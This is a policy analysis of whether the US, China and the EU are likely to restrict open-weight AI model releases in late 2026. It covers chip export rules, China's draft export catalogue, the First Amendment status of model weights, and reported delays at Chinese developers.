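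Alibaba has previously announced a model before publishing its weights. *Alibaba says Qwen3.8 is the world's No.2 AI model* (Constantin, 2026) noted that the company had not yet shown any open weights when it previewed Qwen3.8 in July, but by August Reuters was listing Qwen3.8-Max among the leading open-weight models. Alibaba has promised less for Qwen4-Max. *Qwen4-Max Released* (TecAdmin, 2026) quotes a press release in which Alibaba says it will soon release "open-weight, smaller-scale models" from the series. The company gave no sizes, licence or date.

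The commercial explanation is that customers who want Qwen4-Max now have to buy it through Alibaba's own cloud business. Alibaba is also spending heavily on chips and data centres, with a target of 20 gigawatts of capacity by 2032, and being the only seller of its best model would help fill that capacity.

Regulation could also explain why Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed. Beijing's draft export rules of 16 October would require a licence to export models with at least two trillion parameters, a threshold Qwen4-Max exceeds. But ChinaTalk points out that the draft exempts technology that is already public, which gives developers a reason to publish before the rules become final. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, which is larger than Qwen4-Max, less than three weeks after the draft appeared. The draft therefore did not force Alibaba to keep its model closed, though a company of Alibaba's size may be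 more anxious to avoid a dispute with the government.

Safety could also have played a part. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* connects the model's stronger security measures with worries about hacking by open-weight models. Alibaba removed training data meant to improve attack skills, but Moonshot and Tencent had done the same and still published or promised their weights, so fear of misuse doesn't explain the difference very well. On Alibaba's own charts, Qwen4-Max is about level with K3.1 Pro on one coding test and far behind it on another. If the two models have similar hacking ability, publishing Qwen4-Max would add little to the danger.

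Revenue seems the most likely main reason, although outsiders can't rule out a private warning from Beijing. A company that closed its model for revenue would probably keep its next one closed even if the export rules were dropped, but one waiting for legal clarity might publish as soon as it had a licence.

### The American rule on remote access to chips

The US government can make open models rarer by limiting the computing power available to the companies that publish them, without restricting publication itself. Earlier US rules restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could still rent them in other countries. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule to close this gap, and it took effect three days later. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), the rule aims to undermine the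 ability of companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips.

Under the rule, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if it knows that the centre provides or intends to provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China or other restricted countries. If the centre won't say enough about its customers, the rule treats the supplier as knowing. Linked data centres count together, so a Chinese developer can't simply split one large job among several. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is.

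A chip's processing performance is roughly its theoretical top speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 that is about 990 × 16, or 15,800, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s. On that many chips, a run the size of China's largest would take

$$\frac{2 \times 10^{25}}{750 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} \approx 6.7 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds},$$

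or slightly more than two years. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take 53 years. No developer could stay near the frontier this way.

The rule still allows smaller jobs. In three months, 750 H100s can perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, more than a tenth of the computing in a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That might be enough for a useful update to an existing model. Chinese companies can also use chips inside China. The Commerce Department will consider licence applications case by case, so how strict the rule is in practice will depend largely on how many it grants. Data centres that were already supplying large amounts of computing have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

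### The reported delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

The first reports of an effect came within days, in late November. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters article carried by The Business Times, described delays at two of the most important open-weight developers. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters, in November but had not done so. Moonshot feared that the usual six months between its major releases could grow to a year or more.

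Z.ai's model was already behind schedule when the new chip rule took effect, so the rule can't have caused the original delay. One of Reuters' sources partly blamed OpenAI's and Anthropic's better defences against distillation. Z.ai still hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the source thought the rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters.

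Moonshot is more exposed to the rule because it rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. At that pace, K4, the next major model, would arrive around January 2027, but a person familiar with the company estimated that it could slip to the middle of that year. The forecast of a year or more between releases assumes that Moonshot loses all its overseas computing, which has not happened. The company was looking for chips to rent in Europe and planned to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on theirs. It had also reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia. That sum would have paid for about four or five runs of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the prices in the cost estimate.

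Reuters did not name its sources for any of this, and several of the main claims rest on one person each. Neither company responded to Reuters, and Moonshot has denied that distillation explains K3's performance. People close to a Chinese developer might also exaggerate the harm to get the rule softened. Still, the account is consistent with the chip numbers, since a company that trains on rented foreign chips can't replace them with 750 H100s.

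The restrictions on distillation may matter as much as those on chips. Reuters says they threaten a key advantage of the Chinese companies, their low development costs. A developer that can't learn from a rival model's answers has to produce more of its own training data and run more reinforcement learning, both of which take computing power. The cost of developing a near-frontier open model would then rise from the lower estimate towards the upper one, just as Chinese developers were losing access to chips. Moonshot has reportedly responded by distilling Google's and Meta's models instead, so the cost may not rise much until those companies block it too.

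## Whether the United States would restrict releases

As of early December 2026, no federal rule specifically stops an American company from publishing the weights of a frontier model. Officials in Washington have spent much more effort on whether Americans should keep using Chinese open models. Banning that use would leave Moonshot and DeepSeek free to publish and might encourage American companies to publish more, whereas a ban on publication would end American releases above whatever threshold it set.

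Limited bans on use already exist inside the federal government and will probably spread. A ban on publication looks unlikely under President Trump unless an American open model contributes to a serious attack or obviously could contribute to one.

### From the June order to the August exemption

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release, mainly so that it can check their hacking abilities. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. Ten days later, after reports that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to impose a licensing requirement on one company, Anthropic. It barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. According to NCUSCR,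 a committee on US–China relations, this was the first time the government had treated a frontier model itself as a controlled item.

Commerce restored selected users' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic had negotiated with the government and didn't sue. Around the same time, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and the government approved access customer by customer, the news outlet SAN reports. Neither case involved open weights, but both show that the administration will restrict a model over fears about hacking without waiting for Congress to pass a law.

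Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew attention to open models in July. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Nvidia's Blackwell chips and of copying American models through distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration could sanction Chinese AI companies found guilty of such copying. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that the White House preferred banning specific Chinese models to a blanket ban.

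But on 4 August, administration officials told the leading American companies that Chinese open-weight models would be exempt from the new voluntary tests, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the exemption also covers American open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) relays American reports that an exempt model could still face review if its abilities improved greatly.

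The exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds, because testing a model before release matters most when nobody can withdraw it afterward. It makes more sense as industrial policy. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI, and that formal regulation would be "obsolete 48 hours" after it went through the process. In mid-October the government still hadn't published the testing framework, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders didn't know which models the framework covered.

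### Actions and proposals since October

The strongest action against a Chinese open-weight developer is a Department of Homeland Security order banning DeepSeek from the systems of federal civilian agencies. The order became public in October, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. It doesn't apply to private companies or cover other Chinese models. A month before the order became public, Reuters had found a government website using an Alibaba model.

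On 4 October, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on advanced AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The group has 120 days to review existing laws and the risks of AI, so its recommendations are due around 1 February 2027.

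Few signs so far suggest that the Force will propose limits on open weights. Its charter warns against overregulation, and Clayton had rejected a pause in AI development a few days before his appointment, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. After the Force's first meeting, however, he warned that people could use released open-source models for "nefarious" purposes. At that meeting, the Force set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. It also assigned a study of AI risks to a council led by David Sacks, who accused Anthropic of fear-mongering in 2025 and is unlikely to recommend licences for open models.

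In November, three people told Reuters that the administration was considering making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites. The plan would discourage such use without a ban that might anger businesses or Beijing, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. It was unclear whether the idea had much support in the government.

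Congress has pushed harder. On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into Chinese models. They want to bar these models from federal systems and contract work and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. But they also want a national programme to help American companies build open-weight models, with public computing power and lawful access to American frontier models for training.

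### The evidence in the House investigation

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which ran the investigation with the Select Committee on China, compares Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment. American carriers bought the equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees argue that a model would be even harder to remove, since companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

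The scale of American use supports the comparison. Uren (2026) points out in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. He notes that the figure excludes models that companies run on their own hardware.

The comparison is weaker on security. Someone who runs a model on an isolated server can stop it from sending anything to China, while network equipment has to carry outside traffic. Uren finds the report vague about the risks to businesses and notes that DoorDash, one of the companies the committees examined, already treats its models' inputs and outputs as untrusted. A hidden flaw could still make a model write insecure code, though American models can have flaws too.

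Hackers broke into several large banks and other financial institutions in South Korea in late September and early October. The committees cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This is better evidence of real harm than a benchmark score, though it doesn't show whether the attack would have failed with another model. It also doesn't support the ban the committees propose, because removing DeepSeek from American offices wouldn't stop criminals from using it.

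### Export controls and published information

An export control requires a licence to send certain goods, software or technology abroad. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export, which is why the June order affected some people living there. The Commerce Department can impose this requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, without first writing a general rule.

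The Export Administration Regulations, the main American rules on civilian exports, generally don't cover unclassified technology and software that anyone can obtain and freely pass on, including material on a public website. If Reflection posts a model's weights for free download, it can argue that the rules don't apply to the model. A closed model doesn't qualify because the public can't obtain its weights. Oddly, this gives the government clearer power to restrict a closed model, whose use can be monitored, than one whose weights anyone can copy.

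It is unclear whether the exclusion for published material covers weights that a developer is about to publish. Those weights are still private, so Commerce could send the developer a letter requiring a licence, and the developer could reply that publication doesn't need one. To be sure of winning that dispute, Commerce would probably have to amend its regulations. It has made exceptions to the exclusion before. It kept controls on some published encryption software, and since 2020 it has controlled certain files for 3D-printing guns even when someone posts them online. A similar exception for the weights of models above a danger threshold would be the quickest way to ban their publication, because it wouldn't need a vote in Congress.

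The Biden administration chose to exempt open-weight models from its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, because foreigners could already get something as good. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, just before most of it was due to take effect.

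Even without the exemption, the Diffusion Rule would not have covered today's American open models. The original training of Reflection's Beam probably took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, if it used 20 trillion tokens. Its reinforcement learning ran for about 7 million chip-hours, which adds about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at a generous 10¹⁵ useful operations per second. The total is less than a third of the rule's threshold.

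### The Entity List, sanctions and supply-chain rules

The Entity List names foreign organisations to which Americans can't send controlled items without a licence, but it doesn't forbid anyone to use those organisations' products. Z.ai, also called Zhipu, has been on the list since January 2025. It kept publishing its GLM models, and Hugging Face used one to investigate the July break-in. Adding Moonshot would therefore make it harder for the company to get American chips, but anyone in the United States could still download Kimi. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had listed no company over distillation as of mid-October.

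Treasury sanctions, which Bessent threatened in July, can go further. If the Treasury put Moonshot on its main sanctions list, Americans could no longer do business with the company, so large American hosts could not sign or pay for the agreement that Kimi K3.1 Pro's licence requires of them. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash needs no such agreement, so sanctions on DeepSeek would do less to stop Americans from hosting it.

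Sanctions are harder to apply to a free download, because the emergency-powers law behind most of them protects the exchange of "informational materials" with foreign countries. In 2020, federal judges relied partly on that protection when they blocked Trump's first attempt to restrict TikTok. Moonshot's American users could make the same argument about a file of weights, but no court has ruled on it.

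Commerce's rules on foreign technology in American supply chains also let it forbid business transactions that involve information technology from China or another "foreign adversary" if the technology poses an unacceptable risk. Commerce used these rules in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. They would be the most natural basis for banning particular Chinese models in American business, although they rest on the same emergency law and could meet the same objection. They don't apply to an American company that publishes its own model.

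| Instrument | Use of Chinese open models in the US | Publication by American developers |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Don't restrict it | Could restrict it if Commerce narrowed the exclusion for published information |
| Entity List | Doesn't restrict it | Doesn't restrict it |
| Treasury sanctions | Could block payments and licence agreements, but free downloads are uncertain | Don't restrict it |
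| Supply-chain rules | Could ban particular models in business | Don't restrict it |
| Government purchasing rules | Can ban models for agencies and contractors | Don't restrict it |
| New law from Congress | Could ban it, subject to the First Amendment | Could ban it, subject to the First Amendment |

Most of the powers the government could use immediately therefore apply to Chinese companies and their customers. This partly explains why officials talk much more about the use of models than about their publication.

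### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, and all covered developers must report serious safety incidents to the state. The law has no general exemption for open weights, but it doesn't forbid publishing a model. The compute threshold also excludes most of the models relevant here, because Beam is well below it and no released Chinese model was estimated to have passed it as of October.

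New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That could have become a ban on releasing open weights, since a developer can't reduce the risk after release. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that moved the law towards California's system of disclosure and incident reports.

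In 2026, Illinois legislators worked on bills about frontier safety and about when a developer is liable for catastrophic harm. Liability could matter more than reporting duties to open-weight developers, who can't withdraw a copy that someone misuses.

States could become stricter quickly. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Laws in a few states would be enough to affect most American releases, because Nvidia and Meta are based in California and Reflection is based in New York. But these companies matter to those states' economies, which gives governors a reason to soften bills, as Hochul did.

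### Whether weights are speech

The First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to require permission before someone speaks or publishes. Courts presume that such a requirement, called a prior restraint, is unconstitutional. A licensing rule for open weights would face that presumption if publishing weights is speech, but if publishing them is closer to shipping a machine, the government would need little more than a sensible reason for the rule.

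The main precedent comes from encryption. In the early 1990s, the government classified strong encryption as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. The State Department refused permission for both the source code and the paper describing it, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Bernstein sued, and a district court ruled that the code and the paper were protected speech.

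The case is a weaker precedent than people often assume. SAN explains that an appeals panel sided with Bernstein in 1999, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing, and the case ended without a final appellate ruling. Even a complete victory would have covered source code that people write and read, whereas a file of weights contains billions of numbers that no person wrote and hardly anyone can read.

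Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, uses this difference to argue that distributing weights doesn't automatically deserve the protection given to research papers and source code. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a rule against transferring dangerous weights restricts them because of what they do, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions, even for source code. In 2001, for example, a federal appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that broke DVD copy protection, although it accepted that the program was partly speech.

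*AI outputs are not protected speech* (2024) makes the related argument that a chatbot's answers express the views of neither its developer nor its user, so they have no protected speaker. It accepts that the First Amendment still limits rules on tools that help people speak, though less strictly. That limit could matter a good deal for open-weight models, because many people use them to write.

An opposing article, also in Lawfare, argues that language models are models of expression and so count as "pure speech". Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means. The article concedes that this is contestable and that the government could still regulate AI.

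The argument from function looks stronger for weights that could help someone attack a power grid or make a virus. But the government could have trouble even under a looser standard than strict scrutiny, because it would probably have to show that its rule prevents real harm without restricting much more than necessary. A judge would then have to assess the marginal risk of a release. A ban on publication would be easier to defend for an American model well ahead of every other open model than for one that had only caught up with Kimi.

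A ban on using Chinese models raises different problems. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. A ban aimed at Chinese models' political answers would resemble that law, but one aimed at security would have a better chance of surviving in court. In January 2025 the Court upheld the law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose its American business, mainly because of concerns about the data TikTok collected. A model that runs entirely on American servers collects no data for Beijing, so the government would need other evidence of a security risk.

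The events of June settled little of this. *Gov't hits kill switch on Anthropic!* (2026), in the free-speech newsletter The Eternally Radical Idea, called the export controls a prior restraint or a licensing system. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff lost access, sued the government, but its case is about what export-control law covers and makes no First Amendment claim. Anthropic won a preliminary injunction on First Amendment grounds in another dispute, after the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. That case is about retaliation for the company's stance on military uses, so a court can decide it without ruling on whether weights are speech.

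### A licensing scheme with speech protections

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech. He suggests that lawmakers shouldn't wait for the courts to decide, and argues that any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections. Such a scheme could survive whichever way the courts ruled.

The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Court held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court to block a film, and prove its case there. Other decisions require clear standards, so that officials can't refuse permission because they dislike the speaker.

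For open weights, this could mean that a developer submits a model and the agency has 30 days to test it against published thresholds for hacking and biology. If the agency did nothing, the developer could publish the weights. If it objected, the weights would stay private while the agency made its case to a judge, who would have to be persuaded, perhaps in a closed hearing for the dangerous details. The June order would have failed most of these requirements. Anthropic had 90 minutes, there were no published standards, and Commerce didn't have to go to court first.

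If the protections require the government to prove that a model is dangerous, a developer could publish one with worrying but inconclusive results. Staged release puts the burden of proof on the developer instead, which a court might not allow if it considered weights to be speech. Vagle's approach could therefore make a ban on publication more likely to be lawful, but also less cautious.

### How likely a ban on publication is

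The June order is still the strongest evidence that the government might intervene. It restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5 over fears about hacking, and the government lifted the controls only after Anthropic responded to those concerns. Yet five months later Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which nearly matches Mythos 5 on at least one hacking benchmark. If officials applied the reasoning behind the June order consistently, they would be very worried about open weights.

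On 24 November, less than three weeks after Moonshot published the weights, a White House official told Reuters that the administration's "clear and long-standing policy" was strong support for open-weight models. HuffPost's *Huang's Return To Nvidia Brings Open-Weight AI Debate To Forefront In Washington* also carries a report that Trump and Vance pressed Nvidia's board to bring back Jensen Huang as chief executive, partly because they saw him as the protector of American open-weight models. He had resigned over an affair with a suspected Chinese spy, so the White House accepted political damage by backing his return.

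This restraint may be better evidence of how Washington treats Chinese models than of how it would treat American ones, because it can't order Moonshot to keep its weights private. No American company has yet tried to publish a model as good at hacking as Mythos 5. The administration can easily support open weights while American open models trail both the best closed models and the best Chinese releases.

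Congress has more appetite for regulation. In July, House members introduced a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A bipartisan group of House members has since formed an AI safety caucus, and Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and require audits of AI that helps build new AI. But the power to shut down a model does little once its weights are public, and the reported changes to the FRONTIER Act wouldn't stop anyone from publishing weights. When Congress has dealt with open weights directly, it has mostly favoured them. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, 2026, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*).

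Democrats did not win enough seats in the election to pass restrictions over a president's veto without Republican votes. From January, they will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They would normally need four Republican senators to bring a bill to a final vote. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans.

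Bans on the use of Chinese models are much more likely to expand. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Congress is close to passing tighter chip controls as part of the annual defence bill. A purchasing ban could pass the same way, and if it covered everyone who works on federal contracts, it would affect many large companies. Even without such a ban, Cursor, whose Composer 2 model builds on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, told the House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk.

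These bans would take customers from Chinese developers but leave them free to publish. They could also create a protected market for Reflection, Nvidia and Meta, which might then earn enough from open models to keep making them. A ban on use could therefore leave the release window unchanged or even extend it slightly.

### Events that could change the policy

A major attack on American infrastructure would probably change the policy fastest, but the response would depend on which model the attackers used. If it was Chinese, the government would most likely punish the developer and restrict American hosting, for which it already has legal powers. If it was American, the obvious demand would be to stop the next release of open weights. An attack with a closed model, like the one on Hugging Face, tends to lead to rules for closed models.

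Policy could also change without an attack if an American developer prepared to publish a model as dangerous as Mythos 5. Nvidia's Nemotron 4 Ultra might be the first such model. The August exemption reportedly allows a review after a big advance, and the government could send an export-control letter within hours. Officials would probably ask Nvidia for a delay before trying to order one, because the company would have strong legal arguments and an ally in the White House.

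A formal finding that Moonshot stole American technology would make sanctions more likely. The administration has made this accusation since July but has imposed no penalty, apparently because it also wants stable relations with Beijing. If those relations broke down, officials could act on evidence they say they already have.

The Force's recommendations in February are a more predictable occasion for change. It could propose mandatory tests for both open and closed models, or support Bessent's idea of an independent regulator in which companies have a significant say. But Sacks is in charge of the risk study, so a proposal to help American open models seems more likely. A different president could reverse that policy from January 2029. The exclusion for published information would be one of the easiest rules to change first, because Commerce can rewrite its own regulations.

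## Whether China and the European Union would restrict releases

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, so the Chinese government could stop more near-frontier releases than the US government could. In October 2026 China proposed export licences for its most powerful AI models, but promised to grant them automatically for open releases. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the largest models, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to make a developer stop distributing one.

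Neither China nor the European Union looks ready to stop open releases now. China is more likely to do so later, because its officials can act quickly against a single model and have already drafted most of the rules they would need.

### The draft catalogue and the registration duty

Since 2001 China has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. ChinaTalk notes that recent additions mostly concerned rare earths, magnets and battery materials, where China's dominance gives it leverage over other countries. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48, which proposes 40 more additions, 23 of which concern AI. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, counts six proposed bans and 17 proposed licence requirements among the AI additions.

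These additions are still a draft. The public could comment until 15 November, and the ministries do not seem to have issued a final version by early December. A 17 November article in the state newspaper Global Times, *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), described the consultation as finished and the controls as proposed. An article by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer dated 3 December, *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), also treats them as proposals, though its wording suggests that the firm wrote it before the comment period closed.

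The announcement also requires anyone exporting a technology on the draft list to register first with the Ministry of Commerce. This requirement took effect the same day and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. Exporters must report details including the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value, according to etnet's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). The requirement covers sales of technology to foreigners, licences for use abroad, and changes that put the technology under foreign control. It also covers exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October.

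Publishing weights probably counts as licensing them for use abroad, since an open licence lets anyone in the world use them. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may be meant for open releases. But exporters have to judge for themselves whether they must register, and registration is not a licence. For now, it mainly informs the ministry which companies are about to send what abroad. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with such a register, and thinks Beijing wants the data before it decides what to license.

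### The three tests for a controlled model

The draft would require a licence to export the "core technology" of a powerful model, including its weights, source code, architecture and training methods. A model is covered if it meets any one of three tests:

$$C \ge 10^{26} \text{ FLOP} \quad \text{or} \quad N \ge 2 \times 10^{12} \quad \text{or} \quad \text{global rank} \le 10$$

C is the training compute and N is the total number of parameters, active or not.

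No released Chinese model yet meets the compute test of 10²⁶ FLOP, because the largest have used only about a fifth of that. A model with 104 billion active parameters, like Kimi K3.1 Pro, would have to train on about 160 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. The size test is more likely to cover Chinese models, since their developers favour very large mixture-of-experts models, but a developer could avoid it by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters.

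The ranking test is much harder to avoid. It covers models in the global top ten for overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency or other measures, and the draft does not specify whose rankings count. A model that is mediocre overall could therefore need a licence because it ranked in the top ten on one narrow measure.

| Model | 10²⁶ FLOP | Two trillion parameters | Global top ten |
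|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | No | Yes, 2.8 trillion | Almost certainly |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | No | No, 552 billion | Probably, on at least one measure |
| GLM-5.3 | No | No | Possibly, for coding or hacking |

Kimi K3 would be covered on size alone. It also took first place on a popular leaderboard for web-page coding within a day of its release, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash is far too small to be covered on size, but it matched or beat every closed model in A Security's web-application test. If officials accept that kind of test as a ranking, V4.1 Flash would need a licence.

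GLM-5.3 is the most doubtful case. In October, ChinaTalk found no Z.ai model above two trillion parameters. Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 first among open models for hacking, but many closed models were ahead of it, and it may miss the top ten if the list counts every version of Claude and GPT separately. The delayed GLM-5.5 would be covered because it has roughly three trillion parameters. Alibaba plans models of five to ten trillion, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), so the size test will probably cover most Chinese flagship models within a year or two.

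*New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the American law firm Akin, explains that the ranking test applies at the time of export. A model below two trillion parameters could therefore need a licence in January but not in June, because ten better models had appeared in between. Officials could use this to delay a model until it was no longer near the frontier, without refusing permission to publish it.

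Other entries depend on the training data. The draft would ban exports of models trained on China's "core data" and require a licence for those trained on "important data", a broad category of information whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public safety. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe an exception for models in which important data makes up at most 0.1% of the training data, if the developer also meets several safety conditions. These entries set no minimum model size, so they could apply to a small model that passes all three capability tests. Outsiders usually can't see the training data, so they would find it hard to tell whether officials had applied the rule fairly.

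### Public technology and automatic licences

Technology that is already public would be exempt from all the AI controls. The exemption would clearly cover Kimi K3, which anyone can download. It is less clear whether it would cover weights that a company is about to publish. The American exclusion for published information leaves the same uncertainty, but the Chinese ministry has partly answered the question for its own rules.

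In a statement reprinted by IT之家, China's Ministry of Commerce promised automatic licences for open-source releases of AI technology, so that companies could export as soon as they had filed the paperwork. Companies would not need these licences if publishing a model were enough to exempt it from the rules, so the exemption probably covers weights that are already public, and the automatic licence covers the first release of new ones.

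The promise applies to technologies that need a licence, but not to those China would ban from export. Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that it has no legal force until the ministries publish the final catalogue and the procedures for applying it. Akin adds that not all the details are public. Licences granted within minutes would barely affect open releases, but approval could take months if officials started asking for safety tests.

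A Chinese company could let foreigners use a controlled model through an app or a programming interface without an export licence, because the weights would stay in China. It would need a licence to install the same model on a foreign customer's servers. The easiest legal way to serve foreign customers would therefore be to keep the weights private and sell access, as Alibaba does with Qwen4-Max. This would give companies a small incentive not to release weights openly, even if every automatic licence arrived on time.

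### The proposed ban on offensive hacking tools

The draft would ban the export of AI technology that generates malicious code, adapts it to evade defences and produces new variants that security software doesn't recognise. The ban would apply to technology that meets set performance levels and could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI-assisted tools for finding security flaws would need only a licence, apparently because defenders use them too.

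It is unclear whether the ban could cover general-purpose models. Kimi K3.1 Pro can write working exploits, but Moonshot did not build it to attack government networks. Jincheng Tongda & Neal think the classification could depend on whether a system is mainly designed for a sensitive use, as well as on what it can do. A ban based on purpose would cover specialised attack tools but not general models. If officials looked only at capability, the strongest open models might eventually fall under the ban, and the promise of automatic licences would not prevent that.

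Chinese developers have reason to prepare for the stricter interpretation. The limits that Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba put on their latest models' hacking abilities may have been enough to reassure officials. The ministry says it is worried about non-state groups getting such technology, and such a group would use a modified copy of published weights.

### A closed door or an unused switch

On the most worrying reading for users of open models, Beijing has begun to shut off the supply. Until October, no Chinese export rule specifically mentioned the weights of large models, and the draft revision lists them first among the technologies it would control. The ministry calls the revision routine, but Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told Bloomberg that it was "more than routine maintenance". China has used the catalogue for leverage before. After the Trump administration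 tried to force a sale of TikTok in 2020, China added certain algorithms, which gave Beijing the power to block any deal that included the app's recommendation system.

China also has more to protect than it did two years ago. A company has more to lose by publishing its methods when it leads its rivals, because they can use those methods to catch up. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping tied the protection of intellectual property to national security. If Chinese models overtake American ones, the commercial and security reasons for closing them will both become stronger.

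Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, prefers a different explanation. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), she argues that Beijing is making clear that it can stop open releases, but isn't doing so. Two months before the draft, Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, had described a similar uncertainty in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026). He noted that Xi's July speech called for open source and, immediately after, for AI that stays secure and controllable. He concluded that the government wanted both and had not yet decided how to balance them.

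Webster also argued that Beijing could already stop a release by legal or other means. It had allowed DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so officials evidently considered those risks acceptable. This weakens the case that the catalogue shows a new intention to close the models, because a government that only wanted to stop Moonshot could call the company. A written rule is more useful to officials who want advance notice of each release and the option of stopping it.

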